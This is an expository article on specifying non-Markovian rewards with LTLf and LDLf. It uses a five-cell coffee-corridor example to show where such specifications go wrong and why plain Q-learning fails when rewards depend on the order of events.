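# Specifying rewards with temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), and why rewards that depend on order are hard for Q-learning

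## Background: rewards, Q-learning and sequences of labels

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Someone has to write the rule that assigns rewards, and in the standard theory that rule may depend only on the agent's present situation, the action it takes and the situation that results. Many ordinary tasks do not fit this restriction because their rewards also depend on what happened earlier. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) mentions a robot that should bring coffee after someone has asked for it, close doors after opening them, and enter restricted areas only once it has permission. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which an agent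 must collect wood before it can fill a machine with it. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for statements about the order of events in a finite sequence, and such statements can serve as the rule that assigns rewards.

### A corridor with coffee at one end

A very small task shows most of the difficulties. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2, the coffee is in cell 0 and the office is in cell 4. The agent's two actions are left and right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It picks up the coffee automatically when it enters cell 0. If it then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends. Every other step, including reaching the office without the coffee, gives a reward of 0 and the episode continues.

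A person can easily see that the best plan is to take two steps left, then four steps right. The agent, however, observes only the number of its cell, which does not indicate whether it has the coffee.

### Decision processes and returns

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, an MDP has five parts:

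- a finite set S of states
- a finite set A of actions
- a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function r(s, a, s′)
- a discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1

For the corridor, S is the set of five cells, A is left and right, and p is deterministic. A reward of the form r(s, a, s′) is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The corridor is not an MDP because its reward is not Markovian. The step from cell 3 into cell 4 gives a reward of 1 in some episodes and 0 in others, even though the triple (3, right, 4) is the same.

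A non-Markovian reward also depends on what happened earlier in the episode. Brafman and colleagues write it as a function R from (S × A)\* to the real numbers. The star stands for finite sequences of any length, so R takes the whole history of states and actions as input. *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on building temporal logic into neural networks, points out that transitions can depend on history too. In the corridor, the current cell and the action determine the next cell, and only the reward and the end of the episode that comes with it depend on the past.

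A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is memoryless because these probabilities depend only on the current state. Over an infinite horizon, an MDP always has an optimal memoryless policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Standard algorithms therefore search only among memoryless policies, but this result requires the reward to be Markovian.

What a policy should maximise is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onward:

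G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the six-step plan in the corridor has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because the only reward arrives on the sixth step and is discounted five times. If the agent goes to the office first, gets no reward, walks back for the coffee and then returns to the office, it takes ten steps and its return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With γ = 1, both routes would have a return of 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter one.

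### Q-learning, with one step worked out

The Q-value of a state and an action under a policy is the expected return from taking that action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Write Q\* for the Q-values of an optimal policy. An agent that knows Q\* needs no further planning, because the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q\*. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

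Q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) )

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q\* without knowing p or r in advance. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

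Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r.

Suppose the agent is in the same corridor but no longer needs the coffee, and every arrival at the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent happens to step right from cell 3 into the office, so Q(3, right) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. In the next episode it steps right from cell 2 into cell 3 and receives no reward. The best entry for cell 3 is now 0.5, so Q(2, right) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. With repeated visits, Q(3, right) and Q(2, right) converge to their correct values, 1 and 0.9. The entry for cell 2 rose without an immediate reward because the entry for cell 3 had already risen. In this way, the effect of a reward spreads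 backwards through the table, one state at a time.

While learning, the agent must also try actions that look poor. In a common scheme called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about the optimal policy from steps taken under a quite different policy.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1. Their proof requires bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, infinitely many trials of every action in every state, and learning rates that shrink so that, for each entry, their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. It also requires the mean reward to depend only on the state and the action. This condition is easy to miss because it appears in the description of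 the task and not in the theorem. The coffee errand violates it, and Q-learning fails there when the state is only the cell number.

When the state space is large, a neural network usually replaces the table, as in the deep Q-network (DQN). Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge, even with Markovian rewards.

### Labels and traces

"Coffee, then the office" describes events, but the environment produces cell numbers. A labelling function connects the two. It is a program that reads a step of the environment and returns the step's label, which is the set of named facts true at that step. Toro Icarte and colleagues write the function as L: S × A × S → 2^P, where P is the set of named facts and 2^P is the set of all its subsets. Krug and Neider let L depend on the state alone. This makes no difference in the corridor, because the label there depends only on the cell the agent has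 just entered.

With P = {coffee, office} there are four possible labels. Entering cell 0 gives {coffee}, entering cell 4 gives {office}, and entering any cell between them gives the empty set ∅. The label {coffee, office} never occurs, because the two places are in different cells. The best plan runs as follows.

| Step | Action | Cell entered | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | ∅ | 0 |
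| 2 | left | 0 | {coffee} | 0 |
| 3 | right | 1 | ∅ | 0 |
| 4 | right | 2 | ∅ | 0 |
| 5 | right | 3 | ∅ | 0 |
| 6 | right | 4 | {office} | 1 |

Read from top to bottom, the labels form the trace of the episode: ∅, {coffee}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {office}. The agent that tries the office first produces a longer trace, with {office} in second place, {coffee} in sixth and {office} again in tenth. A trace holds less information than the full history, because an empty label could come from cell 1, 2 or 3. But it is enough to determine the reward, so the task can be stated without mentioning cells. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013), which set out LTLf in its present form, defines a trace as a finite word in which each letter is a set of true propositions.

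Brafman and colleagues use slightly different definitions. They treat each state of the MDP as a set of true propositions, so they need no separate labelling function, and their traces are sequences of states and actions.

A person has to write the labelling function for each environment, and Krug and Neider regard this as the main practical obstacle to the approach. The function must be general enough to serve many tasks and specific enough for the current one, so its author either keeps extending it or tries to foresee every task at the start. Missing labels also limit which rewards can be specified. If no label marks cell 3, no rule over labels can reward the agent for reaching it, although an ordinary Markovian reward could. Even when a label exists, a formula that uses it, such as one about "coffee", depends on the code that decides when "coffee" is true. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues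 (2026) add in *Do It for HER* that most work treats the labelling function as a black box, which invites errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret.

### Sparse is one thing, non-Markovian another

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, often until the whole task is done. The reward for the coffee errand is both sparse and non-Markovian, as are the rewards for most tasks in this field. Olivieri and colleagues note that goals stated as logical formulas naturally tend to produce rare rewards. Each property can occur without the other, but they appear together so often that they are easy to mistake for a single problem.

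A Markovian reward can still be sparse. For example, the task could again have no coffee and a corridor of 101 cells, with the agent starting in the middle and the office at one end. The agent receives 1 for reaching the office and 0 for every other step, so the reward depends only on the current step. An agent that moves at random needs 7,550 steps on average to reach the office for the first time, compared with 14 in the five-cell corridor. Until then, every update leaves a table of zeros unchanged. The theorem of Watkins and Dayan still applies, but it guarantees the right values only in the limit and gives no bound on how long this takes.

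The five-cell example can be changed so that every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent has visited cell 0, and +1 after that. This reward is not sparse, since every step gives feedback. But it is still non-Markovian, because moving from cell 2 to cell 3 gives −1 before the visit and +1 after it. The Q-table has only one entry for both situations, so more feedback does not solve the problem.

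Krug and Neider's own test task lies in between. In a grid of offices, the agent must visit one inner office, then a second, then return to its starting point, and it receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. The intermediate rewards reduce sparsity, but the agent still needs memory because it receives the 10 for returning to the start only if it has already made both visits.

Sparsity is a matter of degree, whereas a reward is either Markovian or not, depending on what the state contains. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) note that a reward for bringing coffee that someone requested earlier and has not yet received is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries. In the corridor, adding one bit for "has had the coffee" would turn five states into ten and make the reward Markovian. The reward would be just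 as sparse, because it would still come only once per episode, at the very end.

Some rewards need more than one bit of memory. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) consider a reward for reaching a goal within k steps of a request, for which the state must include some record of how long ago the request came. Working out by hand what to remember soon becomes laborious, and it is easy to store too little or far too much.

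This line of work began with that difficulty. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed in *Rewarding Behaviors* that such rewards be stated in a temporal logic about the past, and gave an algorithm that builds an equivalent ordinary MDP from the formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi published their account of LTLf in 2013. In 2017, Brafman and colleagues combined these ideas, using finite-trace logic to specify the rewards and automata to supply the memory.

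## Stating "coffee, then the office" in LTLf

An LTLf formula is either true or false of a trace, so it can specify which episodes in the corridor should earn the reward. Several short formulas look like fair translations of "coffee, then the office", but they reward different behaviour.

### Grammar and truth conditions

Let c stand for the fact "coffee" and o for "office". De Giacomo and Vardi build every formula from the facts in P by this grammar:

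φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

The letter a stands for any single fact, which is a formula by itself. The other forms are "not φ", "φ₁ and φ₂", "next φ" and "φ₁ until φ₂". Since ¬ and ∧ can express "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), these need no separate rules.

Whether a formula is true depends on the trace and on a position in it. Number the positions of a trace π from 0 up to last, and write π(i) for the label at position i. The notation π, i ⊨ φ means that φ is true at position i of π. Five rules settle every case:

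- π, i ⊨ a if a is in π(i)
- π, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ is not true at i
- π, i ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ if φ₁ and φ₂ are both true at i
- π, i ⊨ X φ if i < last and π, i+1 ⊨ φ
- π, i ⊨ φ₁ U φ₂ if there is a position j with i ≤ j ≤ last such that π, j ⊨ φ₂, and π, k ⊨ φ₁ for every k with i ≤ k < j

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

The formula φ₁ U φ₂ ("φ₁ until φ₂") requires φ₂ to be true at some position j and φ₁ to be true at every position before j. (De Giacomo and Vardi's prose explanation swaps the two arguments, but their formal rule, given here, is the standard one.) The rule sets no condition on φ₁ at j. In *Eventually, Understanding Operationalizing Misconceptions in LTL*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast this reading of "x until y" with one in which x must also become false at the moment y becomes true. Under that second reading, ¬o U c would require the agent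 to be in the office at the moment it gets the coffee.

The remaining operators are abbreviations, which De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, list together.

| Operator | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F φ (eventually) | true U φ | φ holds now or at a later position |
| G φ (always) | ¬F ¬φ | φ holds from now to the last position |
| N φ (weak next) | ¬X ¬φ | φ holds at the next position, if there is one |
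| φ₁ W φ₂ (weak until) | (φ₁ U φ₂) ∨ G φ₁ | as "until", except that φ₂ may never come |
| last | ¬X true | this is the last position |

"Eventually" includes the present, so F o is true at a position whose own label contains o.

### Three formulas for one errand

Here are three candidates for the coffee errand, each with its truth value on three short traces.

| Trace | F(c ∧ F o) | F(c ∧ X F o) | (¬o U c) ∧ F o |
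|---|---|---|---|
| {c}, ∅, {o} | true | true | true |
| {o}, {c}, {o} | true | true | false |
| {c, o} | true | false | true |

On the first trace, the coffee comes at position 0 and the office at position 2, and all three formulas are true.

The second trace starts in the office. It still satisfies the first two formulas, which only require coffee at some position and the office at a later one. Here, coffee is at position 1 and the office is at position 2. The trace violates the third formula because ¬o U c allows no office visit before the coffee, and this trace has one at position 0.

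In the third trace, the agent gets the coffee and is in the office at the same step, as could happen if the coffee machine were in the office. F(c ∧ F o) is true because "eventually" includes the present. F(c ∧ X F o) is false because it needs a next position and the trace has only one position. The third formula is true because c and o both hold at position 0 and there are no earlier positions to check.

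No two columns are the same, so the English phrase has at least three meanings. A fourth formula, (¬o U (c ∧ ¬o)) ∧ F o, is true only on the first trace. It requires the first coffee to come strictly before the first visit to the office.

The label {c, o} never occurs in the corridor, so the first two formulas always agree there. They also match the reward in the original task, where an early visit to the office earns nothing but does not prevent the agent from earning the reward later. The third formula is stricter, because an agent that enters the office without coffee can no longer satisfy it. The agent starts in the middle, so if it moves at random, it reaches the office first in half of its episodes and can no longer earn the reward in those episodes.

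Robot engineers face the same choice. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) discuss a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(k ∧ F o), with k for the kitchen, and overlook that this still allows the robot to go to the office first. They correct this by adding the condition ¬o U k. Any visit to the office must then fall at or after the first visit to the kitchen, so F(k ∧ F o) can be shortened to F o, and the corrected formula is equivalent to the third candidate.

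Menghi and colleagues also measured how often such differences arise. Two members of the team independently translated 436 English requirements into patterns from a fixed catalogue. Nearly all the requirements came from example programs for one robot development environment. The two chose the same patterns for 112 requirements. At least one marked 102 as ambiguous, and 66 did not fit the catalogue. For the remaining 156, they chose different patterns even though neither saw any ambiguity. This group is the most worrying for anyone who writes rewards, because neither reader had reason to suspect a disagreement.

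Specialists also make mistakes when turning English into formulas. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked attendees of a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics to translate simple sentences about coloured lights. About a third of the answers were wrong, although the attendees were short of time and the figure also covers answers in the infinite-trace logic. One common error was to describe the end of a trace correctly but leave its beginning open. For "red is on exactly once", for instance, people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which allows any number of red lights before the one it describes. F(c ∧ F o) also leaves the beginning open, which is an error if its author meant to rule out going to the office first.

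### When a formula pays

*LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) defines a reward function as a list of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ), where each φᵢ is a formula. After every step, the agent receives rᵢ for each φᵢ that is true of the trace so far. With the single pair (F(c ∧ F o), 1), the corridor agent receives nothing until it reaches the office after getting the coffee. The formula first becomes true at that step, so the agent receives 1 and the episode ends.

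If the episode did not end there, the agent would keep receiving 1 at every step, since F(c ∧ F o) stays true once it becomes true. To reward only the arrivals, one can write F(c ∧ X F(o ∧ last)), which is true when the latest label contains the office and an earlier one contains the coffee. Brafman and colleagues also describe a variant that rewards the agent only for the completed trace, and they point out that the best behaviour can differ between the two schemes.

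Because the agent's reward depends on partial traces, a small slip in notation can change the task. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020) proposes a common syntax for software tools in which a plain X means the weak next (N), and the ordinary next is written X[!]. Someone who types F(c ∧ X F o) into a tool with that convention gets F(c ∧ N F o). This formula is true as soon as the agent picks up the coffee, because there is no next position yet, so the agent would collect its reward in cell 0 without needing to visit the office.

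### Common patterns

Most task descriptions combine a few common patterns. In the table below, r stands for a coffee request and w for a wet floor.

| Pattern | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sequenced visit | F(c ∧ F o) | coffee, with the office at the same step or later |
| Ordered visit | F(c ∧ F o) ∧ (¬o U c) | the same, and no office before the first coffee |
| Response | G(r → F c) | every request has coffee at the same step or later |
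| Never | G ¬w | the robot is never on a wet floor |
| Not before | ¬o W c | no office before the first coffee |

Pattern names vary between papers. Menghi and colleagues, whose catalogue has 22 patterns, call the *response* pattern "delayed reaction" and the *never* pattern "global avoidance". De Giacomo and colleagues call the *not before* pattern "precedence".

An agent that does nothing satisfies "not before" but fails "ordered visit." If an episode contains neither coffee nor office, ¬o W c is true because the agent has broken no rule, but ¬o U c is false because the agent never got coffee. The weak version (W) usually suits a rule about permission, and the strong version (U) usually suits an errand.

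The response formula G(r → F c) allows one coffee to answer two requests, as in the trace {r}, {r}, {c}. The formula is also true when nobody has made a request, so under the step-by-step scheme of Brafman and colleagues, the agent would earn a reward at every step before the first request.

The "not before" pattern restricts only the first occurrence. If a robot needs permission (p) to enter a secure area (s), the formula ¬s W p lets it enter any number of times after one permission. The formula (¬s W p) ∧ G(s → N(¬s W p)) requires a new permission for each entry by restarting the condition after every entry. The next operator N has to be weak, because an ordinary next would make the formula false whenever an episode ended on an entry, even one with permission.

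Menghi and colleagues also define a *strict* ordered visit, which allows only one visit to the first place before the second. In the corridor, an agent that steps left in cell 0 bumps into the wall, stays there and produces the label {c} a second time, so it would fail the strict version of the task even though it hasn't moved. For the related pattern of patrolling in strict order, they give a variation that tolerates such consecutive repeats.

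LTLf can express deadlines measured in steps. "Reach the office within two steps of getting coffee" is F(c ∧ (o ∨ X o ∨ X X o)), and longer deadlines need longer formulas. A deadline in seconds needs a logic that measures time. *MightyPPL* (2025) adapts the robot patterns to such a logic, with formulas that require visiting a list of places in order within the next m units of time.

### What changes when traces end

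LTLf uses the syntax of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL uses infinite traces, and its formulas can mean something quite different on finite ones.

On an infinite trace, G F o ("always eventually o") means that the agent visits the office infinitely often, and F G o ("eventually always o") means that from some point on it stays there. An agent that enters and leaves the office forever satisfies only the first. On a finite trace, both formulas mean only that o holds at the last position. G F o requires F o to be true at the last position, and since there is no later position, o must hold there. If it does, F o is true at every earlier position too. F G o requires o to hold from some position through the last, and o holding at the last position alone is enough. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting the two operators directly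 in each other adds nothing in LTLf.

A formula copied from the robotics literature can change meaning on a finite trace. Menghi and colleagues wrote their patrolling pattern for infinite traces. For a kitchen and an office, it is G F k ∧ G F o. On a finite trace, this formula requires the robot to be in both rooms at once when the episode ends.

De Giacomo and colleagues give a related example, here with coffee and office as its two facts:

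F c ∧ G(c → F o) ∧ G(o → F c) ∧ G(¬c ∨ ¬o)

The formula requires at least one coffee, a later office visit after every coffee, and a later coffee after every office visit, and the two can never happen at the same step. An infinite trace can satisfy it by alternating between them forever. In a finite trace, one of them must come last, without the later event it requires. No finite trace satisfies the formula, so no agent could earn a reward tied to it.

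"Next" also changes. In LTL, ¬X o and X ¬o are equivalent. In LTLf they differ at the last position. X requires a next position, so X ¬o is false there and ¬X o is true. One respondent in the study by Greenman and colleagues explained red ∧ ¬X blue as meaning that the second light must not be blue, which wrongly implies that there must be a second light. Another formula in the study, G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), describes a blinking red light. No finite trace with a red light satisfies it, because each red light requires the light to be red again two steps later.

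De Giacomo and colleagues found the same error in a standard pattern of Declare, a framework that describes business processes by constraints. The pattern was meant to stop task B from directly following task A. Because its formula used the ordinary next instead of the weak next, on finite traces it also banned A from being the last task in the process.

Many formulas are safe, however. De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula "insensitive to infiniteness" if it keeps its truth value when we extend a finite trace with an endless tail in which only a special fact, "end", is true. The three candidates for the coffee errand pass this test, since the tail contains neither coffee nor office. G F o fails it, because the tail makes the formula false on every trace.

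Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* studies an alternative semantics that repeats the last state forever and then applies ordinary LTL. It preserves all the equivalences of LTL, including the one between ¬X o and X ¬o. But it changes one entry in the table of three formulas. F(c ∧ X F o) becomes true on {c, o}, because repeating the label makes o true at the next position. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, repeating the last state suits facts that describe how things are, and an empty tail suits facts that record actions. For example, the agent can still be in the office after the episode ends, but it should not keep picking up coffee.

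### What LTLf can and cannot express

One way to measure a logic is to ask which sets of traces its formulas can pick out. LTLf has exactly the power of first-order logic over finite orders, a language that can quantify over positions ("there is a position x", "for all positions z") and compare them with <. In this language the first two candidates differ by a single sign:

- F(c ∧ F o) is ∃x ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ c(x) ∧ o(y))
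- F(c ∧ X F o) is ∃x ∃y (x < y ∧ c(x) ∧ o(y))

The third candidate becomes ∃x (c(x) ∧ ∀z (z < x → ¬o(z))) ∧ ∃y o(y).

LTLf also has exactly the same expressive power as star-free regular expressions. A regular expression describes sequences using concatenation (written ;), choice (+) and repetition any number of times (\*). Star-free expressions allow complement, meaning "every sequence except these", instead of repetition. The second candidate corresponds to true\*; c; true\*; o; true\*, where "true" matches any label. This is star-free despite its stars because true\* matches every sequence, so it can be written as the complement of the empty set. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) restates this equivalence for LTL and adds that LTL with "eventually" as its only temporal operator is weaker and cannot even express that a sequence begins with one symbol and ends with another.

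LTLf cannot express that a trace has even length. The proof uses traces in which every label is empty, which differ only in length. A formula settles if its truth value stays the same on all such traces longer than some number n. A single fact settles because it is false on all of them. If two formulas settle, combining them with ¬ or ∧ gives a formula that also settles. X evaluates a formula one step later, so it delays settling by at most one step. The formula φ₁ U φ₂ settles too. Once φ₁ and φ₂ have both settled at length n, it is true on longer traces if φ₂ is true, false if both are false, and keeps its value from length n if only φ₁ is true. Every LTLf formula therefore has one fixed truth value on all sufficiently long traces with empty labels, whereas "even length" alternates between true and false as the trace grows.

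By the same argument, LTLf cannot express a bonus for every second delivery when the number of deliveries has no limit, since this requires tracking whether the count is odd or even. It can count up to a fixed number, as in F(c ∧ X F(c ∧ X F c)) for at least three coffees.

### Adding regular expressions: LDLf

Ordinary regular expressions can describe even length, as (true; true)\*, but they have no direct way to write "not" or "and", which makes them awkward for stating tasks. Adding complement is possible but can greatly increase computation time. De Giacomo and Vardi cite a result that even deciding whether a star-free expression matches any sequence can take time beyond any fixed tower of exponentials.

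Their alternative is linear dynamic logic over finite traces, or LDLf, which places regular expressions inside a temporal logic. The version in the 2018 paper by Brafman and colleagues has this grammar:

φ ::= tt | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ⟨ρ⟩φ

ρ ::= ψ | φ? | ρ₁ + ρ₂ | ρ₁; ρ₂ | ρ\*

Here tt is always true, and ψ is a condition on a single label, such as c ∧ ¬o. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace starting at the current position matches the expression ρ, and that φ is true where the stretch ends. The test φ? checks that φ is true without moving forward. The dual form [ρ]φ, short for ¬⟨ρ⟩¬φ, requires φ to be true after every stretch that matches ρ. The formula ff is always false, so [true]ff, abbreviated "end", means that there is no further label to read.

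Even length is then ⟨(true; true)\*⟩end, which means reading labels two at a time and arriving exactly at the end. Here "end" is the point just after the last label. This matters because formulas in the original 2013 version could reach only the last label itself, and an even number of moves from position 0 to that label gives a trace of odd length. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) also allows empty traces.

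LDLf includes all of LTLf. X φ becomes ⟨true⟩(φ ∧ ¬end), and φ₁ U φ₂ becomes ⟨(φ₁?; true)\*⟩(φ₂ ∧ ¬end). LDLf has the full power of regular expressions, which equals that of monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of positions as well as single positions. For example, a formula in that logic can require even length by stating that some set contains the first position and every second one after it, but not the last. LDLf cannot require an episode to contain as many coffees as requests, because regular expressions cannot express an unbounded count.

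LDLf's extra power can also make formulas shorter. Brafman and colleagues describe a physician who should check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), any number of times, before uploading the records to a server (c). The whole cycle can then repeat. In LDLf this is ⟨((a; b)\*; c)\*⟩end. The LTLf version they give joins five conditions and works only if no two of a, b and c can be true at once. Otherwise an LTLf version may not exist. For instance, if a and b are true at every step and c only at the last, the LDLf formula is true exactly when the trace has odd length.

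In the worst case, reasoning in LDLf is no harder than in LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi show that, for both logics, deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula, or whether one formula implies another, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the known methods for solving them may take exponential time. These results concern questions about formulas, such as whether a reward can be earned at all, and do not bound how long an agent needs to learn the task. They rely on translating formulas into automata, which can also supply the agent's missing memory.

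### A goal or a description

So far, each formula has been a goal that only some traces satisfy, and the agent should produce one of those traces. A formula can also describe the environment, in which case every trace the agent can produce satisfies it. In the corridor, G ¬(c ∧ o) is such a description. So is G(c → N(¬o ∧ N(¬o ∧ N ¬o))), because the office is four steps from the coffee and the three labels in between cannot contain o.

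A description of the environment can simplify the goal. If c and o are never true at the same step, written G ¬(c ∧ o), then F(c ∧ F o) and F(c ∧ X F o) are equivalent, so an author who knows this about the corridor can use either one.

A formula's syntax does not show whether it states a goal or describes the environment. As a goal, G(r → F c) requires a robot to bring coffee after every request. As a description, it means that coffee always follows a request anyway, perhaps because a colleague brings it, so a robot whose goal is for coffee to arrive need only make a request and wait. Combining the two in a single reward formula, "if the description holds, then the goal", is also risky. If the description is wrong, every trace that violates it satisfies the whole formula, and the agent receives the reward even if it has not achieved the goal.

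De Giacomo and Vardi use both roles in their proof that reasoning in LTLf is PSPACE-hard. They start from planning problems in STRIPS, a formalism in which each action has preconditions and makes certain facts true or false. Suppose the action "brew" requires water and produces coffee. Its precondition becomes G(X brew → water), meaning that if brewing happens next, there must be water now. Its effect becomes G(X brew → X coffee). Other formulas keep everything else the same, require exactly one action at each step, and specify which facts are true at the start. All of these formulas are descriptions, and the only goal is F g, where g is the condition the plan should bring about. A plan exists exactly when some trace satisfies both the descriptions and the goal. In the coffee-or-soda task, descriptive formulas serve as causal knowledge for a learning agent.

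LTLf can express that brewing never happens without water, but not that brewing is possible whenever there is water, because a trace records only the actions the agent took.

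## Why plain Q-learning fails when order matters

A formula such as F(c ∧ F o) specifies which episodes earn the reward, but an agent that observes only its cell number still cannot learn to earn it. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues note in *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2024) that Q-learning struggles when rewards are sparse and depend on actions in a specific order. It struggles for three reasons: the agent cannot observe how much of the sequence it has completed, it rarely completes the sequence by chance, and its updates pass the reward back to earlier steps slowly. Fixing one of these problems often does not fix the other two.

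### Hidden progress

In cell 2 of the corridor, the agent should go left before it has the coffee and right afterwards. A deterministic memoryless policy has only one action for cell 2. If that action is to go right, the agent never reaches the coffee. If it is to go left, the agent can fetch the coffee but turns back whenever it returns to cell 2. With five cells and two actions, there are 32 such policies, and all of them earn 0.

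An agent that flips a fair coin at every step does better. Let h(k) be the average number of steps it needs from cell k to the coffee. Then h(0) = 0, and for cells 1 to 3

h(k) = 1 + ½ h(k−1) + ½ h(k+1)

In cell 4 a step right hits the wall, so h(4) = 1 + ½ h(3) + ½ h(4). The solution is h(1) = 8, h(2) = 14, h(3) = 18 and h(4) = 20. The agent needs 14 steps on average to reach the coffee and, by symmetry, another 20 to reach the office, for a total of 34. The best plan takes 6. With γ = 0.9, the agent's expected return is about 0.12, compared with 0.59 for the best plan.

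Weighting the coins helps a little. An agent in cell 0 always has the coffee, so it should go right. An agent in cell 4 whose episode is still running never has the coffee, so it should go left. Turning round at both ends cuts the average from 34 steps to 28, and the best weights for cells 1 to 3 cut it by only another third of a step.

Q-learning does not look for well-weighted coins. It picks the action with the highest entry in each cell, and in this task the entries are averages over two different situations. Take the entry for stepping right in cell 3. If the agent has the coffee, the step earns 1 and ends the episode. If it doesn't, the step earns nothing and leaves the agent in cell 4, where the best entry is for stepping back to cell 3. Let w be the share of these steps that the agent makes with coffee. The entry then settles where

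Q(3, right) = w · 1 + (1 − w) · γ² · Q(3, right)

which gives Q(3, right) = w / (1 − (1 − w)γ²).

The share w depends on how the agent explores. A coin-flipping agent steps from cell 3 into the office twice per episode, on average, before it has the coffee, and exactly once afterwards. So w = 1/3, and the entry settles at 0.72. Other ways of exploring lead to other values:

| How the agent explores | Average office entries without coffee, per episode | w | Learned Q(3, right) |
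|---|---|---|---|
| right with probability 1/3 | 0.375 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| right with probability 1/2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| right with probability 2/3 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 7,220 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |

The correct value is 1 with coffee and 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, without it. No single entry can equal both.

In every row, the highest entry is for moving right in cells 0 to 3 and for moving left in cell 4. An agent that follows these entries walks to the office without coffee, then moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. With coin-flipping exploration, the table gives cell 2 a value of 0.65, but an agent that follows the highest entries earns 0.

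The last row describes an agent that follows its own table but takes a random action one time in ten. Once the table favors moving right, this agent needs 15,620 steps on average to reach the coffee from cell 2. The coin-flipper needs 14, so the agent reached the coffee faster before it learned anything.

Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*. When the state leaves out part of the relevant past, Q-learning's estimates still converge with probability 1, provided the exploration policy is fixed and the process has stable long-run statistics. The limit solves a Bellman equation in which averages under the exploration policy replace the true rewards and transition probabilities, so stable estimates are no evidence that the agent has learned the task. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves a similar theorem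 for soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smoothed one, and notes that the learned policy is optimal only for the process defined by such averages.

Chandak and colleagues also bound the error. If the probabilities of the next observation given the agent's state are always within δ of those given the full history, and rewards are between 0 and 1, then the learned values are within δ/(1 − γ)² of the correct ones. In cell 3, the full history determines whether a step right will earn the reward, but the cell number gives only the probability w. In one of the two situations w is wrong by at least one half, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is at least 50. No return in the corridor exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative here, as it is for any task that isn't already close to Markovian.

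Plain Q-learning can solve some ordered tasks without memory. If the agent started in cell 0, with the coffee in cell 2 and the office in cell 4, always moving right would be the best plan. The agent needs memory when a good route returns to the same state and requires a different action there. Gaon and Brafman found that plain algorithms in a simulated robot world sometimes learned a fixed rewarded route and did better than more sophisticated ones. In preliminary further tests, this became much less likely as the world grew.

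### Rare first successes

Even with perfect memory, an agent learns nothing until it has received a reward. Suppose the agent triggers one of m events at random at each step, and the task requires n events in a fixed order. Any wrong event ends the episode. The chance of success is 1/m for each event and m⁻ⁿ for the whole sequence. With four events and a sequence of six, it is 1 in 4,096. After 4,096 episodes, the agent has a 37% chance of never having received a reward.

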